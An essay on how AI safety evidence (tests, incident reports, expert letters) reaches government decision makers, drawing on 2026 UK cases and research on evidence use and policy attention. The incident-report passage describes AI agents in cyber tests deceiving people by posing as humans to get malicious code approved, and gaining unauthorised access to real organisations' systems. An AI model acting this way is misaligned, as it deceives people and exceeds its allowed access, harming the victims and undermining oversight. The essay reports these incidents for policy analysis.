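# When and how AI safety evidence reaches government decision makers

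## What counts as evidence reaching a government

AI safety evidence means the test results, incident reports, expert testimony, forecasts and research that bear on whether AI systems cause serious harm. Companies, universities, non-profit groups and government bodies produce far more of it than any minister or legislator can read. Uptake means the steps by which officials receive that evidence, attend to it, believe it, cite it and use it in a decision. Political scientists have studied uptake since the 1970s, mostly in health, education and social policy, and only recently in AI. Some governments now produce their own safety evidence. Britain has done so since 2023 through what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests the most advanced models.

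### From a test to a decision

By April 2026 AISI had tested Claude Mythos, which the American developer Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its skill at finding unknown software flaws. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's "cyber range", a simulated corporate network where a model must find and exploit weaknesses. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quoted Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who called Mythos the most capable model the institute had evaluated for cyber and said the government had "taken action based on our findings".

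This finding could have stopped at any of five points. The minister first had to receive it, which was easy because AISI is part of a government department and Anthropic had given it early access. A university laboratory with the same result but no contacts in Whitehall might only have published it on its own website. Officials then had to notice the finding, and the Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre did, planning a meeting on Mythos for the following week. Ministers also appear to have believed it. On 15 April one minister, Liz Kendall, cited it in an open letter to business leaders. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, she also urged boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance.

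The last point is whether the government used the finding. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* points out that the government recommended the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones. Soon afterwards the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, told nearly 200 business leaders to sign a "cyber resilience pledge". According to City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow*, the pledge commits them to baseline protections such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that only one per cent of British businesses hold. The finding passed all five points, and it produced a voluntary pledge and more urgent reminders of existing advice.

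Researchers have tried to count how often evidence gets this far. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, surveyed Canadian social scientists in 1998 and asked what had become of their last five years of work. Their ladder has six rungs:

1. transmission: the researcher sends results to the practitioners concerned;
2. cognition: practitioners read and understand them;
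3. reference: practitioners cite them in reports or strategies;
4. effort: practitioners try to adopt them;
5. influence: the results influence a choice;
6. application: practitioners apply or extend them.

Of 1,229 scholars, 868 reached the first rung by sending their results to the practitioners concerned, while the other 361 rarely or never did. The next five rungs were reached by 800, 630, 534, 460 and 412 scholars, with the second-biggest loss at citation, the third rung. The best predictor of climbing was how receptive the researchers thought users were, meaning whether users found the work pertinent, credible and timely. Designing a project around users' needs did not predict reaching any rung.

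These numbers probably overstate the researchers' influence, because the researchers rated themselves, an answer of "sometimes" was enough to pass a rung, and nobody asked the practitioners. The ladder also has no rung for whether officials believe what they read. That is a serious gap for AI, because an official can fully understand a warning about loss of control and still think it is wrong. The steps also don't always happen in order, since a speechwriter can cite a paper that nobody in the office has read.

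### What each kind of evidence can show

A model evaluation tests what a system does on set tasks under set conditions. It establishes a minimum for what the system can do. The Mythos evaluation shows that the model can get through at least one simulated corporate network, and Narayan later narrowed his claim to that. It does not show how Mythos would fare against a well-defended bank. Officials learn less from a failed test than from a passed one, because the same model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

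An incident report shows that something has happened at least once. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents, programs in which a model acts over many steps, had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. The Indian Express' *why AI companies must keep testing powerful AI models* reports that one agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. Such reports usually omit the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate a rate. An exception came that summer, when Anthropic reported that it had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, or about one run in 47,000. This rate covers only what the reviewers detected, in test environments that Anthropic says were misconfigured, so it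 can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

Expert testimony adds judgement. On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help to build their successors. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, and described themselves as "highly uncertain". No single test could have supported such a broad conclusion. But a reader cannot rerun a judgement and has to decide whether to trust the witness. In this case the reader also had to trust the AI developers. According to Inc. Russia, the directors drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as AISI's own three years of research, and acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' internal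 assessments.

Their letter was partly a forecast too. They wrote that automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027. Officials can use a forecast to see what follows if a trend holds, but they cannot check it before they would need to act, and small differences in the trend compound quickly. Kendall's April letter gave a doubling time of four months, down from eight. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every eight months grows less than threefold. Reports also differ on what is doubling. Computer Weekly and techUK both wrote of "frontier model capabilities", whereas ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes AISI's measure as the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete autonomously. If these are the same trend, as seems likely, a finding about hacking became a finding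 about AI in general on its way to the public. The directors also named factors that could slow the trend, including shortages of computing power and of new training data.

Reviews of research weigh many studies together, which makes them the best protection against cherry-picking, but they cannot correct a fault that the studies share. Parkhurst (2016), in *Appeals to evidence for the resolution of wicked problems*, cites an analysis of rheumatology drug trials in which every industry-funded trial in the sample had a positive result. A review of those trials would have found strong agreement. Evidence about AI has a similar problem as long as developers supply much of the data about their own models. Reviews also take time, so they describe older models.

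### Who decides, and with how much time

Legislators vote on bills and budgets and question ministers on every subject that government touches, so most have only a few hours at a time for AI. Their staff do much of the reading and decide which reports to open and condense into a one-page note. Ministers set priorities and approve proposals, sometimes within a day or two. Agency officials write the guidance, standards and detailed rules. They may have technical training and months to do the work, but they can act only within the powers that legislators and ministers give them.

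The letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent to Burnham in November condensed three years of research into four pages. The next day, he read the directors' one-sentence central conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. AISI's officials, who have the full data, were given the slower job of preparing international standards for discussion.

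Most policymakers do not read academic work at all, according to Paul Cairney, a professor of public policy at the University of Stirling. In the Health Research Board's *Inconvenient truths about evidence-informed policy* (2025), he adds that they work under pressure, rely on shortcuts such as trusted sources, and also count surveys, complaints from service users and lobbyists' claims as evidence. Safety researchers therefore compete with trade associations as well as with other researchers.

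### Three kinds of use

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the field for relying too heavily on a model in which an official starts with a question, searches for research, weighs it and applies the answer. They draw on Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how the United States government used social research. According to Conaway, Weiss argued in 1977 that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find solutions. In 1979 she distinguished seven meanings of research use, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises, but most later work uses only three.

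Evidence use is instrumental when the evidence changes a decision. Kendall's open letter is a fair but modest AI example, because the Mythos test seems to explain why she wrote in April but not what she advised.

Evidence has a conceptual use when it changes how people understand a problem, whether or not they decide anything differently. In April, British ministers were treating advanced AI as a hacking problem. By the end of November, Burnham was using AISI's analysis to describe systems that could build themselves without human control, which is a different problem with different remedies.

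Use is symbolic when officials cite evidence to support a choice they have already made, or to look competent. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, calls the first substantiating use, which lends weight to a particular position in a dispute. Kendall's letter partly did this by citing the Mythos result alongside a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that was already under way. The second is legitimising use, which shows that an organisation bases its work on knowledge and so deserves its role. Narayan's response to the August incidents fits this category, because he said that catching such behaviour was exactly what AISI existed to do. Neither remark was improper, and either may have been sincere. In her later book, Boswell argues that policymakers are just as likely to value research for these purposes as for improving policy.

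Boswell also describes signs that distinguish these uses. An organisation that uses knowledge instrumentally ties research closely to its own targets, takes a detailed interest in the findings and does not care whether others notice. One that wants legitimacy publicises its use of research widely, and its decision makers keep looser ties with the researchers. One that wants research to back its arguments publicises it selectively. The signs conflict in the case of the November letter. Burnham asked AISI to publish it, which looks symbolic, but he had also talked with the institute in the preceding days and acted at once, which looks instrumental. He may have wanted both, since a published warning helps to persuade other governments. Boswell tried her scheme on immigration policy in the European Commission, a case she chose because symbolic use was likely there, and she called the exercise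 a plausibility probe. The signs are useful for deciding what to ask about a case, but they are a poor basis for classifying it.

### Why a citation does not prove influence

On 30 November, the day after the date on the letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AISI may have influenced these decisions, but *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists other possible influences. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, and a cyberattack that he suspected AI tools had enabled had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The Budget had also put £500 million more into testing frontier AI and into cyber defences. Seven weeks earlier, the Cabinet Office had announced its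 own measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The letter influenced the decision only if Burnham would have decided something else, or decided later, without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. A citation doesn't show influence, because a minister can add it after making the choice. High attendance at a briefing doesn't show it either. The people who come to a briefing on AI risk are largely those who already worry about it, so comparing attendees with absentees mostly measures prior interest. The Canadian survey can't show influence because it includes no comparable officials who went without the research.

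Choosing at random who gets the evidence would settle whether it made a difference. A researcher can send a summary to a random half of a legislature's members, then compare what the two halves say, propose and vote for. This is impossible with a single prime minister, so the best available substitutes are dated drafts from before and after the evidence arrived, or a similar government that suffered a similar attack but had no such institute to advise it. Even dates can mislead, because Burnham may have learned the substance of the letter in conversations with AISI before the directors signed it.

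Counting citations can also understate how much evidence reaches a government, because it misses conceptual use. Such use is rarely cited, and an official who has absorbed an idea over two years may not remember where it came from.

### What evidence cannot settle

A government may receive the evidence, believe it and still decline to act. Parkhurst does not consider this a failure, though advocates of evidence-based policy tend to. He argues that public decisions are choices between competing values, which cannot be settled by evidence alone. He also distinguishes two faults that critics often treat as one.

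Technical bias comes from doing science badly or misreading it. A politician in Malawi, for example, rejected clinical trials finding that circumcision cut men's relative risk of HIV infection by around 60 per cent, because he mistakenly thought circumcised men still had a 40 per cent chance of infection. Issue bias arises when the choice of what to measure, or which studies to cite, favours one concern over another. It is harder to see because the evidence may be sound. Studies of American gun laws that count deaths tend to support control, while studies of how criminals behave towards armed citizens can support arguments against it. By 2001 Viagra had beaten placebo in all 16 of its randomised trials, but that did not make it a public health priority.

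AI evidence is open to the same objection. AISI's cyber range measures a model's ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic was meanwhile giving large technology companies early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. A test of that defensive work might have made the same model look like an asset. Both tests could be valid, but they would push a government towards different priorities. Harms that nobody has built a test for do not appear in the test results.

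People can also agree on the findings but disagree on the remedy. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The two men do not obviously disagree about what AISI found. They differ over how far to trust the companies and how much to demand of them, and how much to demand is a question of values.

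Officials can use Parkhurst's objection as an excuse, claiming to have weighed things differently when they have not weighed them at all. Values also distort how people read facts. In one experiment Parkhurst describes, people who were better with numbers were more likely to misread data in a biased way when the data concerned gun control. A fair check is whether the government states the finding correctly and says what it considered more important. Critics can answer a misstated finding with evidence, but another evaluation will not settle the argument if the government describes the risk accurately and still prefers faster growth.

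## Bounded rationality and the shortcuts decision makers use

Before officials can weigh safety evidence against their values, they have to understand it, and most have little time or technical knowledge for that. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, called this condition bounded rationality. People mean to choose well, but they have limited time, limited information and limited ability to process it.

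Simon argued against an ideal in which a government sets its aims, collects all the relevant facts and picks the policy that serves those aims best. *The myth of ‘evidence based policymaking’ in a decentred state* (Cairney, 2020) lists the ways real governments fall short of this ideal. They cannot cleanly separate facts from values, rank their aims consistently, gather all the information or process what they gather. According to Simon, they use rules of thumb to cut the analysis short and reach a good enough decision. He called this satisficing, which means setting a standard for what is acceptable and stopping at the first option that meets it.

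### Ten minutes for an AI bill

Suppose a legislator has ten minutes to take a position on a bill that would make AI developers report serious incidents to a federal agency. Finding the best position would take weeks, because she would have to list every version of the bill that might pass, predict how each would affect safety, companies and her constituents, and compare them. Instead she looks for an acceptable position, meaning one that she can explain in a sentence, that hurts no large employer in her district, and that a colleague she trusts on technology supports.

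Her adviser goes through the options one at a time. She rejects supporting the bill as written because a software company in her district has complained about the paperwork. Supporting it with an exemption for small companies passes all her tests, so she chooses that at minute six, before the adviser reaches the last option, in which independent inspectors would check the companies' reports. If the three options were worth 40, 65 and 90 points to her and her standard was 60, she would settle for 65 points when 90 were available.

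This may be reasonable, since she may have better uses for the time a longer search would take. For anyone bringing her evidence, the order of the options matters, because she stops before reaching a better one further down the list. Evidence also makes no difference unless it is relevant to one of her tests. A careful study of how often AI incidents happen would not have changed her position, but one sentence from the trusted colleague could have. Her standard can also change. Simon thought people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when they are not.

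### Cairney's two kinds of shortcut

Cairney sorts policymakers' shortcuts into two groups. Officials using "rational" shortcuts start from a goal and rely on a few people or publications they consider reliable. Those using "irrational" shortcuts go by emotion, habit, belief and familiarity. In a talk transcribed in Open Society Foundations' *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2016), he describes the irrational kind as gut-level judgements that people make almost instantly and then try to back up with evidence.

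He puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks these judgements look consistent and sensible to the officials who make them, even though scientists may see only bias and ideology. He therefore urges researchers to find out why an official uses a particular rule, and whether they can influence it, before complaining about it.

The two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. A legislator who relies on one think tank may have chosen it for its record or because it shares her politics, and she may not know which. One test is whether she would stop relying on it after it got several things wrong. If she would, her trust is a working rule about reliability. If nothing it published could change her mind, her trust is closer to loyalty. British ministers' reliance on the AI Security Institute looks like the first kind, since the institute had been testing models for nearly three years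 when they acted on its Mythos result.

### Why more evidence does not settle what the problem is

Cairney also distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce, from ambiguity, the possibility of understanding the same problem in several ways. For example, a laboratory can reduce uncertainty about how often AI agents break out of a test environment by running more tests. But more tests might not settle the ambiguity over whether a breakout is a security flaw, a defective product or an early loss of human control. Each interpretation points to a different agency and a different remedy.

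Cairney therefore concludes that more evidence addresses only uncertainty. More reports do not give officials more time or capacity to read them, so bounded rationality remains a problem. Officials also look for information that fits the problem as they already define it. An official who thinks of AI as a cybersecurity problem will ask for more cybersecurity tests. Cairney argues that new evidence must be combined with persuasion to draw attention to a problem and make officials willing to see it differently.

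When evidence is ambiguous, decision makers can weigh it to suit their politics. *Let's look at the facts* (Christensen, 2018) describes an experiment in which Danish city councillors judged which of two invented schools performed better overall. One had higher test scores and the other had happier pupils, so there was no correct answer. When the schools were labelled only A and B, councillors who favoured public services tended to put wellbeing first, and those who favoured private provision tended to put test scores first. Other councillors were told that the school with higher scores was public and the one with happier pupils was private. In this group, most supporters of public services put test scores first, while supporters of private provision moved towards wellbeing. More accurate test scores would not have resolved the disagreement, because the councillors' standard for a good school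 depended on which school was public and which was private.

Cairney's distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity is less sharp than it looks. If breakouts stopped as soon as engineers repaired one piece of software, the case for calling them a security flaw would be much stronger. Evidence can settle some disputes about what is causing a problem, but it does much less to settle the disputes over values that Parkhurst describes.

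### When a quick rule is a good rule

Some psychologists object to treating shortcuts as errors. Cairney cites work associated with Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies "fast and frugal" rules, which use very little information but still work well in the setting where people apply them. An experienced legislator who checks only who drafted an amendment may judge it as accurately as a colleague who reads every page, and much faster.

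There is some evidence that professional experience can protect people from bias. Christensen reports a study of American state judges whose ideology influenced their views on climate change and marijuana, much as it did for the general public. It did not affect their answers when they interpreted statutes, as they are trained to do. Their professional habits of mind seem to have protected them only within their own field.

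Rules like these become accurate through feedback. A legislator soon finds out if a lobbyist has misled her about a road budget, and she can stop trusting him. She gets no such feedback about the long-term risks of AI, because the events have not happened and may never happen. Many of the rules she applies to AI will therefore come from other subjects, and how well they worked there is weak evidence of how well they work for AI.

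### Do officials respond to evidence?

Researchers can test how officials read evidence by giving them figures that have only one correct reading. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take a survey, and 954 took part. One table showed 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied parents at one school, and 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied at another. The second school does better, with 84 per cent of parents satisfied against 77 per cent at the first (the article gives 75), even though the first has more satisfied parents.

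When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same numbers labelled "public school" and "private school". Danish local politicians argue constantly about whether private companies should provide public services, and the labels had a large effect. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 per cent of councillors answered correctly when the figures suited their views. When the figures strongly contradicted their views, 38 to 61 per cent did, close to the rate expected from guessing. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, and ordinary Danes showed a bias of similar size.

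The researchers expected more evidence to make the facts harder to resist. They showed councillors results for one, three or five kinds of medical rehabilitation, with the same provider ahead by the same margin each time. When the private provider was better, the gap in the rate of correct answers between its supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the number of results rose from one to five. Most of this growth came from supporters, whose rate rose from 77 to 92 per cent, while opponents' rate hardly changed. The gap also grew when the public provider was better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

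Christensen also found that asking the councillors to justify their answers in writing made them rely more on their political attitudes, whereas ordinary citizens seemed to rely on theirs slightly less. Christensen and Moynihan (2024) likewise conclude that politicians are more resistant than the public to attempts to correct their bias. This may be because politicians get so much practice defending positions.

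These results have some weaknesses. The councillors knew that the figures were invented and that nothing depended on their answers, and people sometimes use surveys to show support for their own side. A councillor with long experience of public schools might also have relied on that experience, which would be reasonable in real life, although the question told her to answer from the table. Or the councillors may have used the labels as a quick cue without wanting to defend their beliefs. Baekgaard and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot fully separate these explanations. Someone presenting evidence to a busy politician faces the same practical problem whichever explanation is right.

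Safety evidence rarely comes as a puzzle with one right answer. More often it gives officials a reason to revise an estimate, and Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how they do this. Their model can be written as:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k is the weight a person gives to the study. Someone who expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, and sees a study that finds 5, ends up at 4 if k is one-half. She ignores the study if k is 0 and adopts its result if k is 1. The correct weight depends on how precise the study is compared with her own estimate. If the two are equally precise, k should be one-half. If the study's margin of error is twice as wide as hers, k should be one-fifth.

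Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. The policymakers expected better results from development programmes than the researchers did. They were also more certain, even though they knew the programmes less well.

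All three groups seemed to share two biases. They gave more weight to results above their expectations than to results equally far below them. In one version of the analysis, k was 0.17 higher for good news. In a stricter version, which left out people whose answers did not fit the model, the difference fell to 0.08 and could have been chance. The participants also paid too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while a perfect reasoner would expect 4.1. She would also be confident that the true effect lay within a range that was about a third too narrow.

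The participants took more notice of uncertainty when money was involved. In another part of the survey, they divided a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choices would be carried out. When they saw stronger results for cash transfers, they gave that programme 7.1 percentage points more of the money. When the results had wide margins of error, they gave it 8.4 points less and put 5.7 points more into research. In a follow-up experiment, people judged precision better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of its margin of error. An AI laboratory could therefore state how many test runs a result is based on.

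The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited a random selection from 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters had successfully encouraged people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect across everyone invited was about four points. Because the invitations were random, mayors' prior interest cannot explain the result.

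It is less clear that the research itself made the difference. Some mayors may simply have learned that such letters exist, and a recommendation without studies behind it might have worked as well. However, the session also changed how effective mayors and their tax officials believed the letters were, which suggests the findings mattered.

### Why the experiments disagree

Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on the beliefs of 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors. The officials were willing to give up part of an experimental budget, worth about 36 dollars on average, to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. On average they moved their estimates towards the result, and further when the study was larger, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their beliefs, or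 good news over bad, but warn that their own estimates were imprecise.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the Danish results, because the officials were doing different things. The Danish councillors had to work out percentages on a subject that divides their parties. The Brazilian officials were given a study's conclusion on a subject where they had less to defend, and the mayors at the tax session learned about a cheap way to raise revenue from an organisation they already trusted. The same politician could misread a table about private schools and still adopt a tax letter. The disagreement over good news is harder to explain, but the evidence for that bias was already uneven, so it may not be very strong among officials.

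None of these experiments tested whether officials will take an expensive and controversial step because of evidence. In AI policy, a standard form for reporting incidents resembles the tax letters, and officials may well adopt it if a trusted body shows them that it works. A pause in the development of advanced AI is much more like the Danish dispute, because it touches on old arguments about how far governments should restrain business. I expect officials' existing views to matter far more in that case.

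### Risks with no track record

All of this evidence concerned things people had already tried, with results that could be counted. The findings probably carry over fairly well to AI evidence of the same type. To judge Anthropic's three break-ins in more than 141,000 test runs, for example, readers had to relate a small number to a large one, which many of the Danish councillors failed to do. Readers may also remember whichever of the two numbers fits their existing view of AI's dangers.

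These findings apply less well to forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers cannot check whether an official has read such a forecast correctly, so they cannot measure bias in the same way. Under Vivalt and Coville's formula, an official should also give little weight to a forecast with a very wide margin of error, so she may be reasoning correctly if she barely changes her estimate after hearing one.

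Even a small change in an estimate can be a good reason to act. If an official moves from a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster to 1 in 200, she still thinks disaster is very unlikely, but the expected harm is five times as great. The experiments did not test whether officials take this increase in expected harm into account. They also cannot show how a preference for good news would affect judgments about dangers. Officials might accept reassuring test results too readily, but the participants in Vivalt and Coville's study were judging programmes meant to help people, and warnings may affect people differently.

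The Brazilian mayors also had the advantage of leaving the session with something they could do. A forecast of catastrophe often comes without a tested remedy, so an official can believe it and still have no option that meets her standard.

### The committee leader who spoke to Axios

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reports how an anonymous ranking member, the most senior Democrat on a congressional committee, reacted. The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker also supported a select committee on AI, a special panel drawn from across a chamber,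 because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject when the panel could do it for them.

The lawmaker relied on at least three shortcuts. The judgement that Coxon was wrong seems to rest on existing belief, a kind of shortcut Cairney calls "irrational", although the article does not give the lawmaker's reasons. It also does not address Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe, which is much easier to check than a prediction of extinction. Several current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed that they held that belief.

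Trusting speakers less when they make extreme predictions is a more defensible rule. Legislators hear many dire warnings from people who want money or attention, and most of those warnings turn out to be exaggerated. If 98 out of 100 are false, a legislator who dismisses them all will be right 98 times. But the harm from the two she gets wrong may outweigh the benefit of being right about the rest. The rule also works against honest witnesses, because someone with good evidence of an extreme danger would have to make an extreme prediction. Experience is also unlikely to correct the rule, since a legislator would learn that she had wrongly dismissed a warning of extinction only when it was too late to act.

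The lawmaker could have used a better rule in hardly any more time by asking what the speaker stood to lose and whether other informed people agreed. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, so his warning is hard to attribute to financial self-interest. His former colleagues' support is also evidence, but it is weaker than if they had reached their views independently, because people who work at the same company can share the same mistakes. These facts don't show that Coxon was right about the danger, but they were enough to justify a closer look.

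Leaving the learning to a select committee is a "rational" shortcut, and in principle a good one. A single panel with expert staff can study AI far more thoroughly than dozens of offices working separately, and Congress already depends on this kind of division of labour. But the panel did not yet exist, and the House Democratic leader had not decided whether to create one if his party won the majority. Until the panel existed, the lawmaker's staff would be waiting for expertise that nobody was developing. Even with a panel, they would need some knowledge of their own to judge its advice and apply it to their committee's bills.

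The lawmaker's rules could also conflict. If the select committee spent a year on the evidence and concluded that Coxon's warning was justified, it would bring the lawmaker an extreme prediction.

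## Why government attention moves in jumps

A legislature cannot debate thousands of problems at once, so it leaves most of them to small groups of specialists and debates only a few itself. The lawmaker who wanted a select committee on AI was proposing to handle that subject the same way. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, argue that this division of labour causes policy to change little for years and then a great deal in a short time. They call the pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

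### Specialists work in parallel, leaders on a few issues at a time

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from Herbert Simon's distinction between parallel and serial processing. An organisation processes issues in parallel when separate units work on them at the same time. For example, farm officials can adjust a crop subsidy in the same week that aviation officials revise a maintenance rule. It processes them serially when the whole organisation deals with one issue, or a few, before moving on to the next. The American president and Congress handle prominent issues serially.

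The specialists in each group are the officials, legislators and lobbyists who follow a subject closely. They bargain with the same people every year and attract little publicity, so they mostly make small changes. When a single interest dominates the group, Baumgartner and colleagues call this a policy monopoly. A policy monopoly depends on outsiders accepting a simple, favourable image of the policy. Civilian nuclear power had such an image when Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. As long as outsiders stay away, the specialists can absorb pressure for change through negative feedback, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room.

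When leaders take up an issue, the feedback can turn positive, meaning that each change makes further changes more likely. For example, a newspaper investigation leads to a hearing, the hearing gives other newspapers a story, and more committees then claim jurisdiction over parts of the issue. Most of the newcomers want change, and they often overwhelm the specialists who used to control the policy. Reforms still often fail when leaders have to decide, but according to the theory, large changes require leaders' attention.

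### Friction, and a report published in month three

Leaders are slow to take up an issue because of friction, which is anything that makes it hard to turn a warning into a decision. Some friction is mental, since someone has to notice the warning, understand the problem and think of a remedy. The rest comes from rules, such as those requiring two chambers and a president to agree on a law. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares this with an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds. When they slip, the size of the movement reflects the accumulated pressure and not just the last push.

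This example uses invented numbers. Two governments receive the same warnings about a danger over six months. One responds each month in proportion to that month's warnings. The other does nothing until the warnings add up to at least 10 units, then responds to all of them at once.

| Month | New warnings | Running total | Proportional government | Threshold government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
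| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

Suppose the warning in month three is a research report. Under the threshold government, anyone who judges the report by what happens in the next two months will call it a failure. If researchers gave the report to half of a legislature and stopped measuring in month five, they would find no effect.

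The response in month six depended on the earlier warnings as well as the large event that had just happened, though most people would credit the event. The event's 6 units needed at least 4 of the 6 units that came before to reach the threshold. The report was not essential, because the total would still have been 11 without it. It was one of several early warnings that were decisive together, although no single one was. A much stronger report, worth 6 units instead of 1, would have raised the total to 10 in month four and brought the response forward by two months.

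This example assumes that officials remember earlier evidence. If they forgot half of the backlog every month, the total in month six would be only about 7, and the government would still do nothing. The report's contribution would have shrunk to an eighth of a unit. Unlike an earthquake fault, which stores pressure on its own, a government relies on people and files to retain evidence. Staff leave, and a new minister may never read the old reports. Whether early evidence influences a later decision therefore depends partly on whether somebody keeps using it.

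The threshold also changes. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, an issue gets attention more easily when leaders are already dealing with a related one, as happened with issues connected to the "war on terror". During a war or an economic crisis, unrelated issues get attention less easily. In the example, a threshold of 5 would have produced a response in month four, and a threshold of 15 would have produced none.

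A high threshold can be useful. If the first five months' warnings were false alarms, the government that responded in proportion to them wasted its effort. The framers of the American constitution deliberately made it hard for small movements to change policy. The drawback is that a government with a high threshold also waits when early warnings are right, and then has to make up for lost time.

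### What sets off a burst

A burst can begin when people start to see an issue differently, or when a different body starts to handle it. Opponents of nuclear power drew attention to accidents and environmental damage, and the policy monopoly began to collapse once nuclear power's favourable image was in dispute. Jones attributes such reversals to shifts in attention, not to changes in what people want. A legislator may care about both growth and safety all along, but she cannot easily think about both at once. She supports a reactor while she is thinking about growth and opposes it when a scandal makes her think about safety.

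Campaigners who fail in one government body can also try another. If Congress will not act, a state legislature may, and its decision can bring the issue back to Washington. Leaders may turn to an issue after one dramatic event or after many smaller ones that add up.

For example, the US federal government played only a modest role in crime policy before the late 1960s. Then riots broke out in many cities, and three measures of attention peaked at about the same time: crime stories in the New York Times, the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled, adjusted for inflation, between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and specialists again took charge of crime policy. Crime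 was rising in those years, but Baumgartner and colleagues put more weight on people's growing sense of insecurity. They do not claim to know whether the press, the public or Congress moved first.

British AI policy in 2026 looks similar. Between April and November, a hacking problem for one department became a question of human control for the Prime Minister's Cabinet committee, so both the issue's image and the body in charge changed. However, such changes are easy to find after the fact.

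New institutions often outlast the burst of attention that created them. When that attention fades, specialists take charge of the issue again, but they work under different rules and may have to share power with a new agency. Britain's Cabinet committee will have had this kind of lasting effect if it is still commissioning work after newspapers stop covering the issue.

### Looking for jumps in hearings, laws and budgets

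Almost any single policy has quiet years and busy ones, so one case proves little. Researchers therefore examine all of a government's subjects together. For congressional hearings, they work like this:

1. They assign every hearing between 1947 and 2002 to one of 19 broad topics.
2. They calculate each topic's share of the hearings held that year.
3. They calculate the percentage change in each share from year to year, so that a rise from 2 to 3 per cent of all hearings counts as a change of 50 per cent.
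4. They combine all the changes in one chart and compare its shape with a bell curve, which statisticians call the Normal distribution.

If a government responded in proportion to its problems, its yearly changes in attention should form something close to a bell curve. It faces thousands of largely unrelated problems, and the sum of many independent rises and falls tends to have that shape. Friction should instead produce a tall peak of years with almost no change, very few moderate changes, and "fat tails" with many extreme changes.

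Kurtosis is the usual measure of this shape:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean change)⁴ ÷ (average of (change − mean change)²)²

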